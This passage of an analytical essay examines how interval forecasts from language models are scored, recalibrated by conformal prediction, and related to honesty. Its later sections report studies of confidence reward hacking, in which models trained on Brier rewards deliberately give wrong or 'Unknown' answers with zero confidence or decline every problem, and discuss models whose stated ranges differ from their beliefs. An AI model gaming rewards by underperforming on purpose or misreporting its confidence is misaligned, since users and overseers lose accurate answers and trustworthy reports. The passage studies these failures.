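Ranking the methods by score exactly reverses their ranking by calibration. Historical simulation was the only method to pass a standard calibration test, and it had by far the worst score. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules built on such tests could reject the best forecasts and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis.

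The split can also reveal differences that do not show in the overall score. When Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional forecasts of American inflation with a survey of consumers, the two groups' average scores usually did not differ significantly. The groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination.

### The recalibration step

The split depends on knowing the best range for all the questions that received a given range. A language model may give a different range to nearly every question, which leaves only one answer for estimating the best replacement for each range. The best replacement for "20 to 50" would then be the answer itself, say "35 to 35", with a score of zero. If this were true of every range, all the recalibrated scores would be zero, and the model's entire score would count as miscalibration.

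*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this problem made unworkable a natural way of splitting the CRPS that Candille and Talagrand proposed in 2005. Hersbach published a more practical method for sets of weather simulations in 2000, but its discrimination term can be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of information. Other methods split the Brier score at every threshold, or the quantile loss at every level, and add up the results.

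Arnold and colleagues use isotonic regression, which requires recalibrated forecasts to keep the order of the originals. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) had already used it for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives chances of rain of 10%, 30%, 40% and 80% on four days, and only the second and fourth are wet. The observed frequencies are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so they fall from the second day to the third although the forecast rises. The method merges those two days and gives both the average, so the recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. Four days are too few to justify changing 80% to 100%, so the method can mislead when the sample is small.

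The choice of method can greatly change the result. For forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport with an average CRPS of 0.75, Arnold and colleagues report these miscalibration terms:

| Method | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 |
| Isotonic regression on whole distributions | 0.34 |
| Quantile loss at every level | 0.18 |
| Brier score at every threshold | 0.16 |
| Hersbach (slightly modified) | 0.08 |

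The isotonic method always gives a miscalibration figure at least as large as those from the quantile loss and the Brier score, because it tests a stronger form of calibration. The percentage of a model's score attributed to miscalibration therefore means little without the name of the method.

For ranges, isotonic regression counts one range as higher than another if neither of its ends is lower. "30 to 60" is higher than "20 to 50", but "30 to 40" lies inside "20 to 50", so the method cannot order that pair. If most pairs cannot be ordered, the method has few constraints and again fits each answer too closely. Allen and colleagues say it typically needs at least 500 questions to give reasonable estimates. In one of their examples, which used 433 test cases about school test results, only 51% of the pairs of ranges from one method could be ordered. That method appeared to have both high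 discrimination and high miscalibration, which they attribute to the shortage of ordered pairs.

Dimitriadis and Puke prefer a straight line, in which each recalibrated quantile is a + b × the original. Fitting two numbers per quantile requires much less data than fitting a free curve. But a line can miss more complicated faults, such as ranges centred too high for small and large quantities but not for those in between.

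Even a simple correction looks better on the questions used to fit it than on new ones. Suppose a calibrated forecaster with normally distributed errors gives 90% ranges, and an evaluator uses 50 answers to find the best constant to add at both ends. On average, the constant will improve the score on those 50 questions by roughly 2% and worsen it on new questions by about as much. Evaluators can avoid mistaking this improvement for evidence of miscalibration by fitting the correction on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

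### FermiEval and its adjustment

Epstein and colleagues did this with FermiEval, using questions from a public collection of Science Olympiad problems. They used 500 questions to fit the correction and another 500 to test it. The questions cover physics, biology, chemistry, earth science and everyday life, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (10¹¹, according to the answer key). All the answers are whole powers of ten, most with exponents between −20 and 40.

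The three main models were small and inexpensive even by the standards of October 2025, when the paper appeared. Two were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's description of the experiment lists Grok-3-mini as the third, but its table of scores lists a version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. Epstein and colleagues also tested three models with downloadable weights, including Qwen2.5-32B, and found them overconfident too.

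Coverage averaged about 65% for 99% ranges, and it fell short at lower levels too. GPT-4o-mini's ranges covered 63% of answers when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, while ranges computed from its token probabilities covered 85% to 90%.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the stated ranges by conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set the width of new ranges. For 90% ranges, the procedure has four steps:

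1. For each of the 500 fitting questions, calculate how far the true exponent y lies outside the range from L to U. The formula is max(L − y, y − U), which is negative if y is inside. If the key is 13, the range "14 to 15" gets 1 and the range "12 to 15" gets −1.
2. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the result at position 0.9 × 501, rounded up, which is the 451st. Call it q.
4. Subtract q from the lower end and add it to the upper end of every range in the test set.

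If a new question comes from the same source as the other 500, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 501 results. So the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 451/501, just over 90%. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the model's errors, but it does not cover questions of another kind.

Every result in FermiEval is a whole number, so q must be a whole number too. For GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges, a q of 1 would have added 2 to every width and taken 20 points off the score for each of the 37% of questions where the range missed the answer, an average net gain of 5.4 points. The actual gain was 7.14, so q must have been at least 2. A range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pennies therefore became at least as wide as 10¹¹ to 10¹⁷.

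After the adjustment, all three models were close to their nominal coverage. Their scores also improved, especially at the 99% level:

| Model | Score before, 99% | Score after, 99% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 237.57 | 108.98 | 54% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 318.56 | 125.31 | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 321.91 | 122.24 | 62% |

The abstract reports a 54% reduction, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone, while the text reports 59.4%, the reduction in the average score across the three models.

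### How many questions the adjustment needs

At higher levels, the adjustment depends on fewer and more extreme misses. With 500 fitting questions, q is the 50th-largest result for 90% ranges, the fifth-largest for 99% ranges, and the largest for 99.8% ranges. Five badly wrong entries in the answer key could therefore determine how much the procedure widens every 99% range.

The procedure needs at least 9 questions for 90% ranges, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, it gives no answer, because the position it uses is beyond the end of the list. One of the two exams in *CausalDS* has seven tasks per run with a 95% range that a scorer can check, well below the minimum of 19.

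Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. Each dataset had 100 questions and they used 30% of the usable replies for fitting, so each correction rested on at most 30 answers. With 30 answers and 95% ranges, the rule selects the largest error, so a single odd reply can set the width of every other range. The resulting ranges cover 96.8% on average over many repetitions, but in about one repetition in five their true coverage is below 95%. They recommend at least 15 fitting questions, but 15 is too few for a 95% guarantee, because even the largest of 15 errors guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75%.

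### Three orders for three models

In FermiEval's results for 90% ranges, the same three models rank in three different orders. The last column of the table shows the raw score divided by the adjusted score.

| Model | Raw score | Score after adjustment | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.92 (1st) | 20.78 (1st) | 7.14 (2nd) | 1.34 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.93 (2nd) | 23.32 (3rd) | 5.61 (1st) | 1.24 |
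| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.96 (3rd) | 21.57 (2nd) | 9.39 (3rd) | 1.44 |

The raw score is the relevant one for people who will use the ranges as written. It combines knowledge and calibration, weighted by the penalty of 20 for each power of ten by which a range misses.

The adjusted score matters to someone who has enough answered questions to make the correction. It comes closer to measuring what the models know, though it still includes any faults the correction leaves behind. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal methods adjust the ranges of an existing forecaster and do not test whether a model can produce calibrated ranges itself, so the adjusted score measures the model and the correction together.

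The gain measures how much of the raw score came from ranges that were too narrow overall, so a smaller gain is better. Haiku had the largest gain and moved ahead of Grok after the adjustment. Its ranges apparently reflected more knowledge than Grok's but were also more overprecise. Unlike in the case of models A and B, the extra knowledge was not enough to make up for the overprecision in the raw score.

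These rankings are uncertain. The paper gives no margins of error, and a single miss by ten orders of magnitude changes a model's average by 0.4 points, half the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Haiku after adjustment. The ranking by gain also changes with the confidence level. Grok had the smallest gain at 90%, but GPT-4o-mini had the smallest at 95% (12.90, against 16.68 for Grok and 20.11 for Haiku) and at 99%. The ranking by raw score was the same at all three levels.

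### What one constant leaves out

At the 90% level, widening every range by the same small amount improves the average score as long as more than 10% of the ranges miss, for the reason given earlier for a single range. Conformal adjustment would also widen the ranges further under that condition, so the constant that corrects the coverage also gives the best average score of any constant. Other kinds of correction may do much better, so the gain from a constant can be far smaller than the full miscalibration term.

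Extending both ends of a range by a constant does not re-centre it. The 90% ranges described earlier, which have the right width but sit one standard deviation too high, have an expected score of 6.45. Extending both ends by 0.64 standard deviations restores 90% coverage and lowers the score to 5.51. Shifting the ranges back down would lower it to 4.13, so the constant achieves only about 40% of the improvement that recalibration could. The ranges also need shifting, in this case upward, on the health questions where Hobor and colleagues' models guessed far too low.

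Adding a constant also cannot correct ranges that are too wide on some questions and too narrow on others, because it keeps the differences between their widths, whether or not those differences are right. Allen and colleagues note that many conformal methods produce ranges of a fixed width, which have the right coverage overall but ignore how hard each question is.

Hobor and colleagues instead multiply the stated widths by a factor q. To find q, they divide each error by the width of the stated range and take a high quantile of the results. The range for each new question then extends q times its stated width on each side of the estimate. If a model's ranges are all too narrow by the same factor, this corrects them exactly. Adding a constant to them would widen the narrowest too much and the widest too little.

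FermiEval reports that q was typically between 2 and 5 and concludes that the ranges needed to be two to five times as wide. But under its formula, the new range extends q full widths in *each* direction, which makes it 2q times as wide as the original, or four to ten times. Multiplying also can't widen a range of zero width, though adding a constant can. FermiEval's prompt allows such ranges when a model puts nearly all its probability on one power of ten.

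### Gain as a measure of self-knowledge

The gain from recalibration is an imperfect measure of how well a model judges its own knowledge, because it still depends partly on how much the model knows. If model B were as overprecise as model A, giving 68% ranges labelled as 90%, its gain would be 2.42 against A's 1.21, because its errors are twice as large. The ratio of raw to adjusted score would be 1.29 for both, so the ratio is the fairer comparison. At the 90% level, however, both measures put the three FermiEval models in the same order.

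A small gain does not show that ranges are reliable enough for their users either. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) corrected the ranges of three weather models as new observations came in. For a 90% range, the method widens later ranges after each miss and narrows them by one-ninth as much after each success, so the two balance when one range in ten misses. This brought average coverage almost exactly to its target but hardly changed the CRPS, because scores vary little near their best value. A farmer who relies on a rain forecast may still care about the difference in coverage, and Asch and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee does not extend to extreme weather.

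A model can also get a gain of zero by giving every question the same wide range, provided that range holds the middle 90% of the benchmark's answers. Such a range would need no adjustment, and anyone could estimate it from the public collection of questions. A much wider range would not work. If a model always answered "10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰" on FermiEval, every result in the first step would be negative, the adjustment would narrow the range sharply, and the gain would be large. A model that always gave the 90% range would rank ahead of all three real models on gain alone. Its discrimination would be zero and its score would equal the uncertainty of the questions, so publishing the adjusted score beside the gain would reveal the problem.

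A model that tries to answer can have the same fault in a less obvious form. In the earlier test, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the 90 easy questions and 10 on the 10 hard ones. The table compares three models that give the same estimates but put different ranges around them. It assumes that the estimates themselves give no clue to which questions are hard.

| Ranges | Coverage | Expected score | Gain from the best constant | Full miscalibration |
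|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for each question | 90% | 7.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Same width for every question | 90% | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide on easy questions, single numbers on hard ones | 89.8% | 21.4 | less than 0.01 | 13.5 |

All three models have equal knowledge of the answers, but only the first properly uses its knowledge of which questions are hard. The gain from a constant does not distinguish them. The full miscalibration term detects the third model's error, because an evaluator with enough data would notice that its narrowest ranges miss the truth most often. It does not detect the second model's error, because that model's ranges contain the truth 90% of the time given everything the ranges reveal. The second model's failure to recognize hard questions instead lowers its discrimination, where it looks like ignorance of the answers.

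Psychologists make a similar distinction for confidence in single answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) separates metacognitive calibration, which is whether overall confidence is at the right level, from metacognitive sensitivity, which is whether confidence is higher when the answer is right. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. The paper adds that sensitivity depends heavily on how well the model does the task, so comparisons of self-knowledge have to control for task performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that splitting the Brier score into three parts does not do this. It recommends measures that psychologists designed for the purpose, such as meta-d′, but these apply to answers that are right or wrong, not to numeric ranges.

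A comparable test for ranges would keep each model's midpoints and replace all its widths with a single width, fitted on other questions to give 90% coverage. The difference between the two scores would show how much the model's own widths contribute. In the table, the first model's widths improve its score by 8.7 points, the second's contribute nothing, and the third's worsen its score by 4.9 points. A model that gave the same range everywhere would also get zero, so it would no longer rank first by doing so.

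A model could exploit this measure too, by deliberately giving poor midpoints with very wide ranges on some questions, which would make its widths look informative. This would worsen its ordinary interval score, so evaluators would need to report both measures.

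## Whether a good score shows honesty

Splitting an average score into calibration and knowledge doesn't measure honesty. A range is honest if its two numbers match what the model believes, whether or not the belief is right. Since proper scores reward forecasters for reporting their beliefs, a good score can look like evidence of honesty. The argument has four steps:

1. Under a proper score, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its belief.
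2. The model has a belief about the quantity.
3. It chooses its range to get a good score.
4. A better score therefore shows a more honest range.

It is a theorem that a forecaster gets its best expected interval score for a 90% range by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles it believes. This rewards honesty only if the prompt specifies those quantiles and the forecaster is trying to optimize its expected score rather than beat a rival. Even then, the incentive is weak near the honest answer, where small changes to the range barely affect the expected score.

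### Honest models with different scores

The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are true. If those three hold for two models, both models report exactly what they believe, so honesty can't explain any difference between their scores. For example, the ideal and climatological forecasters described earlier are both honest, but the ideal forecaster scores much better.

The score compares the stated range with the truth, but honesty depends on how the range compares with the model's belief. If P is the report, Q is the belief, and W is the actual distribution of outcomes given what the model knows, then the average score estimates S(P, W) = H(W) + d(P, W), which doesn't include Q. A measure of dishonesty would be d(P, Q), the extra loss the model should expect, according to its own belief, from reporting P instead of Q.

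Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, but the model's estimate of it is 1. The model could give its honest 90% range or one twice as wide.

| Range | Coverage | Expected score | Extra loss the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 59% | 12.5 | 0 |
| Twice as wide | 90% | 8.25 | about 2.5 |

A developer who trained this model to double its ranges would improve its score by a third and make it less honest.

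The argument would be sounder if it also assumed that the model's belief is calibrated. Any departure from that belief would then worsen the expected score. But an evaluator who could confirm this assumption would already be able to measure the belief, and could compare it directly with the stated range.

### What could count as a belief

The second step requires something in the model that could serve as its belief about a number. Researchers have looked at next-token probabilities, the spread of repeated answers, and the model's internal activity as candidates.

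Epstein and colleagues built ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. They had the model reply with only a whole-number exponent, then took the probabilities of its most likely first tokens and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They collected whole numbers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the nominal level. The range ran from the lowest to the highest number collected.

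| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 |

If the token probabilities are the model's belief, that belief is fairly close to calibrated at the 90% level, and the model misreports it in its stated ranges. The 90% row would then also be a counterexample to the fourth step, because the ranges that matched the belief scored worse than the ones that didn't.

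There are several reasons to doubt that reading. The ranges from token probabilities are not the pair of quantiles that the interval score rewards, and one candidate far from the others can make them very wide. If the model gives 60% to an exponent of 14, 20% to 13 and 11% to 25, its 90% range runs from 13 to 25. A negative exponent starts with a minus sign, which is often a separate token, so the first token may not show which number would follow. The paper also describes flattening or sharpening the probabilities to get the best score on the fitting questions, but says elsewhere that the method needs no such questions. If the 85% comes from adjusted probabilities, it was obtained partly by using known answers. Finally, the model gives the bare number without any reasoning, while the prompt for stated ranges allows some, so the two methods may be measuring the model's estimates before and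 after reasoning.

Reading the probabilities after the reasoning causes a different problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The average probability of the answer's tokens differed from the actual success rate by about 36 percentage points, because the model had usually reached an answer while reasoning and the final tokens only repeated it. A correct answer still had a higher probability than an incorrect one 72% of the time, the best result of the seven methods compared.

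Repeated answers avoid this problem, since the model can reason to a different number each time. But training affects how much the answers vary. Suppose a model gives 10¹⁴ a 60% chance of being right and 10¹⁵ a 40% chance. If it answered in those proportions, it would be right 52% of the time, and if it always answered 10¹⁴, it would be right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, even if it is no more certain than before.

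*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of narrowing in medical diagnosis. Thirty answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis contained about four different diagnoses on average. A model trained to give three at a time produced about eight different diagnoses in the same number of answers. Part of the difference arises because the second model's training penalized repeats within a reply, but that model also found more of the correct diagnoses.

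*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* uses a small separate network, called a probe, to read a model's internal activity (its hidden states) before the model writes anything. Llama-2-7B was given series of numbers to continue, and its next number was sampled 100 times for each series. The probe learnt to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the hidden states in the model's last eight layers. On artificial series of four different sizes, the probe's 90% intervals covered between 90.5% and 91.3% of the samples.

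That coverage refers to the model's own samples, not to the true next value. If the model always continued a series with numbers between 20 and 30 when the truth was 80, a good probe's intervals would still cover 90% of the samples but never contain the truth. The paper compares the probe's single-number predictions with the true values, but doesn't do this for the intervals. The predictions had an average squared error of 0.0562, about the same as the 0.0555 for the average of the model's samples.

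The probe learns to predict repeated answers, so the method is also less independent of them than it may appear. It shows that information about the spread of the answers is present before the model starts writing, but not that this spread is what the model believes about the world. The probe's accuracy falls on unfamiliar data. Its 90% intervals covered 88.5% of the samples on real series from collections it had trained on, 82.1% on collections it had not seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

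None of the studies described here compares all three measures with the ranges stated by the same model on the same questions. Until one does, whether a range counts as honest may depend on which measure the evaluator treats as the model's belief.

### A narrow range that could be sincere

Epstein and colleagues attribute overprecision to a model using only part of its full belief in each run. This explanation makes it harder to tell whether a good score shows honesty, because a range based on that part misreports the full belief but accurately reports what the model was using at the time.

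Epstein and colleagues note in a footnote that one could defend a model's very narrow range on the grounds that its belief really was that narrow on that occasion. They therefore want the belief to be the same in every run and, where it isn't, the model to report the average over all runs. That is a sensible standard for a forecast but a demanding one for honesty, because a person who overlooks a relevant fact and gives too narrow a range has made a mistake but hasn't lied.

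The hypothesis predicts how ranges should vary from run to run, which could help to distinguish the cases. For a bell-curve belief with a standard deviation of 1 and a 65% slice, the lower end of a 90% range should move between −1.85 and −0.30. The width should stay between 1.6 and 2.1, compared with 3.3 for the full belief. A model that habitually writes narrow ranges could instead give nearly the same range every time. Ranges that varied as predicted would be consistent with the hypothesis but wouldn't prove it, since random sampling of tokens also makes answers vary.

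An appendix to the same paper blames reasoning for inflated confidence. It defines a "Tunnel Index" as the uncertainty in the model's answer minus the average uncertainty that remains once the model has written out its reasoning, and treats a positive index as a sign of inflation. But good reasoning should also reduce uncertainty. A forecaster who starts undecided between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ and then does the calculation correctly will have a high index and no reason to be less confident. To show that the confidence is inflated, researchers would have to check how often the reasoning leads to the right answer.

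### Evaluation without an incentive

Little in an ordinary evaluation supports the third step, that the model chooses its range to get a good score. The FermiEval prompt, for example, doesn't mention the interval score or the penalty for a miss. The researchers calculate the score afterwards, and the result doesn't change the model. A developer may have trained the model on a similar score beforehand, but the evaluation can't show whether this happened.

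A simple test would be to state the penalty in the prompt and leave out the nominal level. In one version, each unit by which the range misses the true value could be penalized as much as 10 units of width, and in another, as much as 200. A forecaster trying to minimize its expected loss would give its 80% range in the first case and its 99% range in the second. For a bell curve, the second range is about twice as wide. If the model gave the same range in both cases, the score would not be influencing its answers.

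### Training on a proper score

Training is different because the score changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a formula scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often reward only correctness, which favors guessing over expressing doubt.

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

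reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, and its highest value, p², rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. "Other tasks" are six sets of questions not used in training.

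| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with hardly any loss of accuracy. On other tasks it halved the error, but the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is large.

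In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a piece of GPU code would run than a reference version, by assigning probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. The calibration error was 0.441 before training. It fell by 0.031 with a reward for correctness alone, by 0.025 with an added CRPS term and by 0.106 with an added Brier term. The Brier version was also better at ranking the candidate pieces of code, although Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS version to be better at this because the CRPS gives credit for near misses.

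The small size of the CRPS term may be part of the reason. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to one speed range and 40% to the next one up, but reports 100% for the first. Its expected Brier loss rises by 0.16. Its expected CRPS rises by only 0.023, a seventh as much, because the CRPS in this experiment is averaged over seven thresholds. The reward for choosing the right range was 1 in both versions, so the CRPS term had much less influence than the Brier term. The calibration error also uses only the probability of the most likely range, while the CRPS depends on the probabilities of all the ranges.

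### Where training goes wrong

Rewarding a model with a proper score can make it worse at its task if the model also controls the answer its confidence refers to. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has an expected Brier loss of 0.21 if it tries and honestly says 30%, but a loss of zero if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and says 0%.

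RLCR removes the incentive to give up because trying has an expected reward of 0.09, while giving up has a reward of 0. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for trying becomes 2p² − p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is negative whenever p is below one half. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with each reward on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

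| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In some runs with hackable rewards, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that does this can get a perfect Brier score, and its stated confidence is honest, but the score doesn't show whether it is giving its best answer.

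Another failure occurs when the model rarely tries the right response. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models almost always stated high confidence before training, even when their answers were wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below one half. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced the calibration error but did not make the model better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

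They trace this to how the training program adjusts the model. The push towards a value is the chance that the model writes it, multiplied by how far the value's reward exceeds the average. Suppose the right confidence is 60%, and the model writes 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 60% in the remaining one. The push towards 60% is then about 0.0012. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.031, or 25 times as strong.

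*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version, in which a model could answer "I don't know" to mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0.4 and a wrong answer earned 0. Under a standard training method, a small Qwen model ended up declining every training problem, for an average reward of 0.4. Under a method designed to prevent this, the same model solved 21% and declined 58%, for an average reward of about 0.44. Even training directly on a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the answers that maximize it, since the standard method missed a better strategy that the model was able to learn.

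### An interval score as the reward

None of these experiments used the interval score as the reward. Doing so would remove one of the problems, because the question fixes the quantity and a model can't make the task easier by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The expected score of an honest range is also proportional to the model's uncertainty, so finding out more always helps.

A common training step could undo most of the penalty for a miss when a model states 90% ranges. In GRPO, a method Wang and colleagues describe, the model answers each question several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When the truth lies above all the ranges in a group, raising the upper end by one unit improves the reward by 19. When the truth lies inside them, lowering the upper end by one unit improves it by 1. This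 difference makes the 95% quantile the best upper end. But rewards vary much more within a group that misses, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the two effects on the reward nearly equal.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if the two ends vary independently, by the same small amount, and the forecaster's belief is symmetric. Let t be the chance that the truth lies beyond each end. The pushes on the upper end balance when

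0.999t = 0.707(1 − 2t) + 0.053t

The left side is the outward push from misses above, and the right side is the inward push from hits and from misses below. The solution is t = 0.30, so ranges labelled 90% would contain the truth only about 40% of the time. For a bell curve, they would be about a third as wide as honest ranges. Without the division, the equation is 19t = (1 − 2t) + t, which gives the correct t = 0.05.

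The division breaks the guarantee because the divisor depends on the answer, as it does when a score is divided by the true value. Tan and colleagues left the division out when they trained on confidence, and a developer who wants honest ranges should do the same.

### Honesty or only calibrated output

If the training makes the model calibrated, its reports may now match a belief it already had, or the training may have changed the belief. Alternatively, the model may have learnt which questions it tends to get wrong and now writes suitable numbers, whatever it believes.

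The separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiment shows that the last possibility is realistic. This classifier, another copy of the Qwen model, reads a finished answer and estimates the chance that it is right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to the RLCR model's 0.03. Because the classifier judges another model's answers, its calibration doesn't show honesty about its own. A model that rates its own answers could be using the same surface clues. On unfamiliar tasks, though, the RLCR model was better than the classifier at telling right answers from wrong ones (68% against 58%, where guessing would give 50%). Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLCR model may benefit from the internal information it used to find the answer, which would be closer to what people mean by honesty.

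One way to check for a real belief is to add up the confidence a model gives to competing answers, as in the multiple-choice experiment described earlier. After RLCR training, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above it on other tasks. But a total of 100% doesn't prove that the model has a coherent belief. Puri and colleagues trained a model to give three answers with a confidence for each, and tested it on a hard version of HotpotQA. Fewer than 30% of the sets included the right answer, so the totals should have averaged less than 30%, but the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%.

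Wang and colleagues' remedy for concentrated confidence shows that training can improve calibration without considering what the model believes. Before the reinforcement learning, they have the model try each question 50 times and then teach it what confidence to write. If it solves a question 20 times out of 50, they label each correct response 0.7 and each incorrect one 0.2. Both labels come from an answer key, so the model learns to write numbers that fit its record. This extra stage improved calibration under five training methods.

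The choice of proper score matters too, which it wouldn't if training always led to the honest report. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards under which the true chance of being right is the best confidence to state, but which penalize errors differently. Under one of them, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.077 by saying 80% but only 0.038 by saying 40%. Rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. The theory of proper scores describes the best possible report, but these models didn't reach it, and whether they erred toward overconfidence or underconfidence depended on the reward.

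### Tests that bear on honesty

A direct test of honesty has to vary something other than the true answer. One design asks the same question at the same nominal level but changes the audience or the stakes. Whether a pupil or an insurance company asks about pennies, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the model's belief are the same, so its stated range should be too. If the model gives the insurer a wider 90% range, at least one of the two ranges doesn't match its belief. The test can't show which one, and it works only if the description of the audience carries no information about the quantity.

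The nominal level is essential because without it a forecaster could reasonably be more cautious when more is at stake. Arora and colleagues trained a model to do this with single answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, wrong answers made up 79.1% of its responses when the prompt told it to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and 8.9% when the prompt told it to be careful and avoid guessing. Correct answers fell by only about three percentage points. A request for caution can therefore change a model's output substantially while its knowledge stays the same. The change isn't dishonest, since the model was following instructions about when to answer.

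Bets offer another test. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz, from earlier work by Kalai and others, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Someone who wants the highest expected score should answer only if they think the chance of being right is above t. The same payoffs would work for a range that the model has already stated:

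| Points lost if the range misses | Accept if the chance of a hit is above |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model might write "90% sure" but refuse a bet that gains 1 point if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. It would then be acting as if its chance of being right were below 80%. This test is limited because the model's reply to the bet is also just text. The points have no effect on the model unless they are used in its training, and it may have learnt to decline anything that resembles gambling.

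The most direct test of honesty measures what a model believes separately from what it states. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, does this for factual claims. It asks the model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it under some pressure to say otherwise. It counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, even if the statement happens to be true, and does not count a sincere mistake as a lie.

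A version for ranges would need a measure of degree, because two ranges can differ slightly without contradicting each other. An evaluator could calculate how much of the model's own distribution falls inside the stated range. If a 90% range contains only 60% of the model's repeated answers, it is too narrow for that distribution. This calculation needs no answer key, so it would work for quantities that nobody knows, and a mistake like the one in FermiEval's pennies question wouldn't affect it. However, it would still be subject to every doubt about whether repeated answers or token probabilities represent a belief.

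Researchers have done little of this for ranges. Epstein and colleagues came closest. They built ranges from token probabilities, but they graded both these and the stated ranges against the answer key, and didn't report how much of the token probability fell inside the stated ranges. Other studies described earlier varied the nominal level, wording, amount of reasoning or available information, which can show that a model's ranges are unstable or inconsistent. None of those studies set out to compare ranges for different audiences or stakes, or offered the model bets on its own ranges.

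### Calibration as the part that matters to users

Many people who use forecasts would say they need less than these tests require. A farmer cares whether a weather model's 90% ranges for rainfall are right nine times out of ten, not whether the model believes them. On this view, calibration is the part of honesty that has practical value, and the rest is of only philosophical interest. Some technical work rests on the same assumption. Tan and colleagues say that their rewards encourage a model to be honest about its confidence, and they judge the results mainly by accuracy and calibration.

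The view is convincing when the questions are all of one kind and the answers soon become known. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a search used the model's forecasts to choose which pieces of code to time on real hardware. It matched or beat an ordinary search on four of six tasks with the same number of measurements. An engineer running such a search can check the forecasts every day and has no reason to care how the model produces them. For this user, a dishonest model with well-calibrated ranges would be better than an honest one that misjudges its own accuracy.

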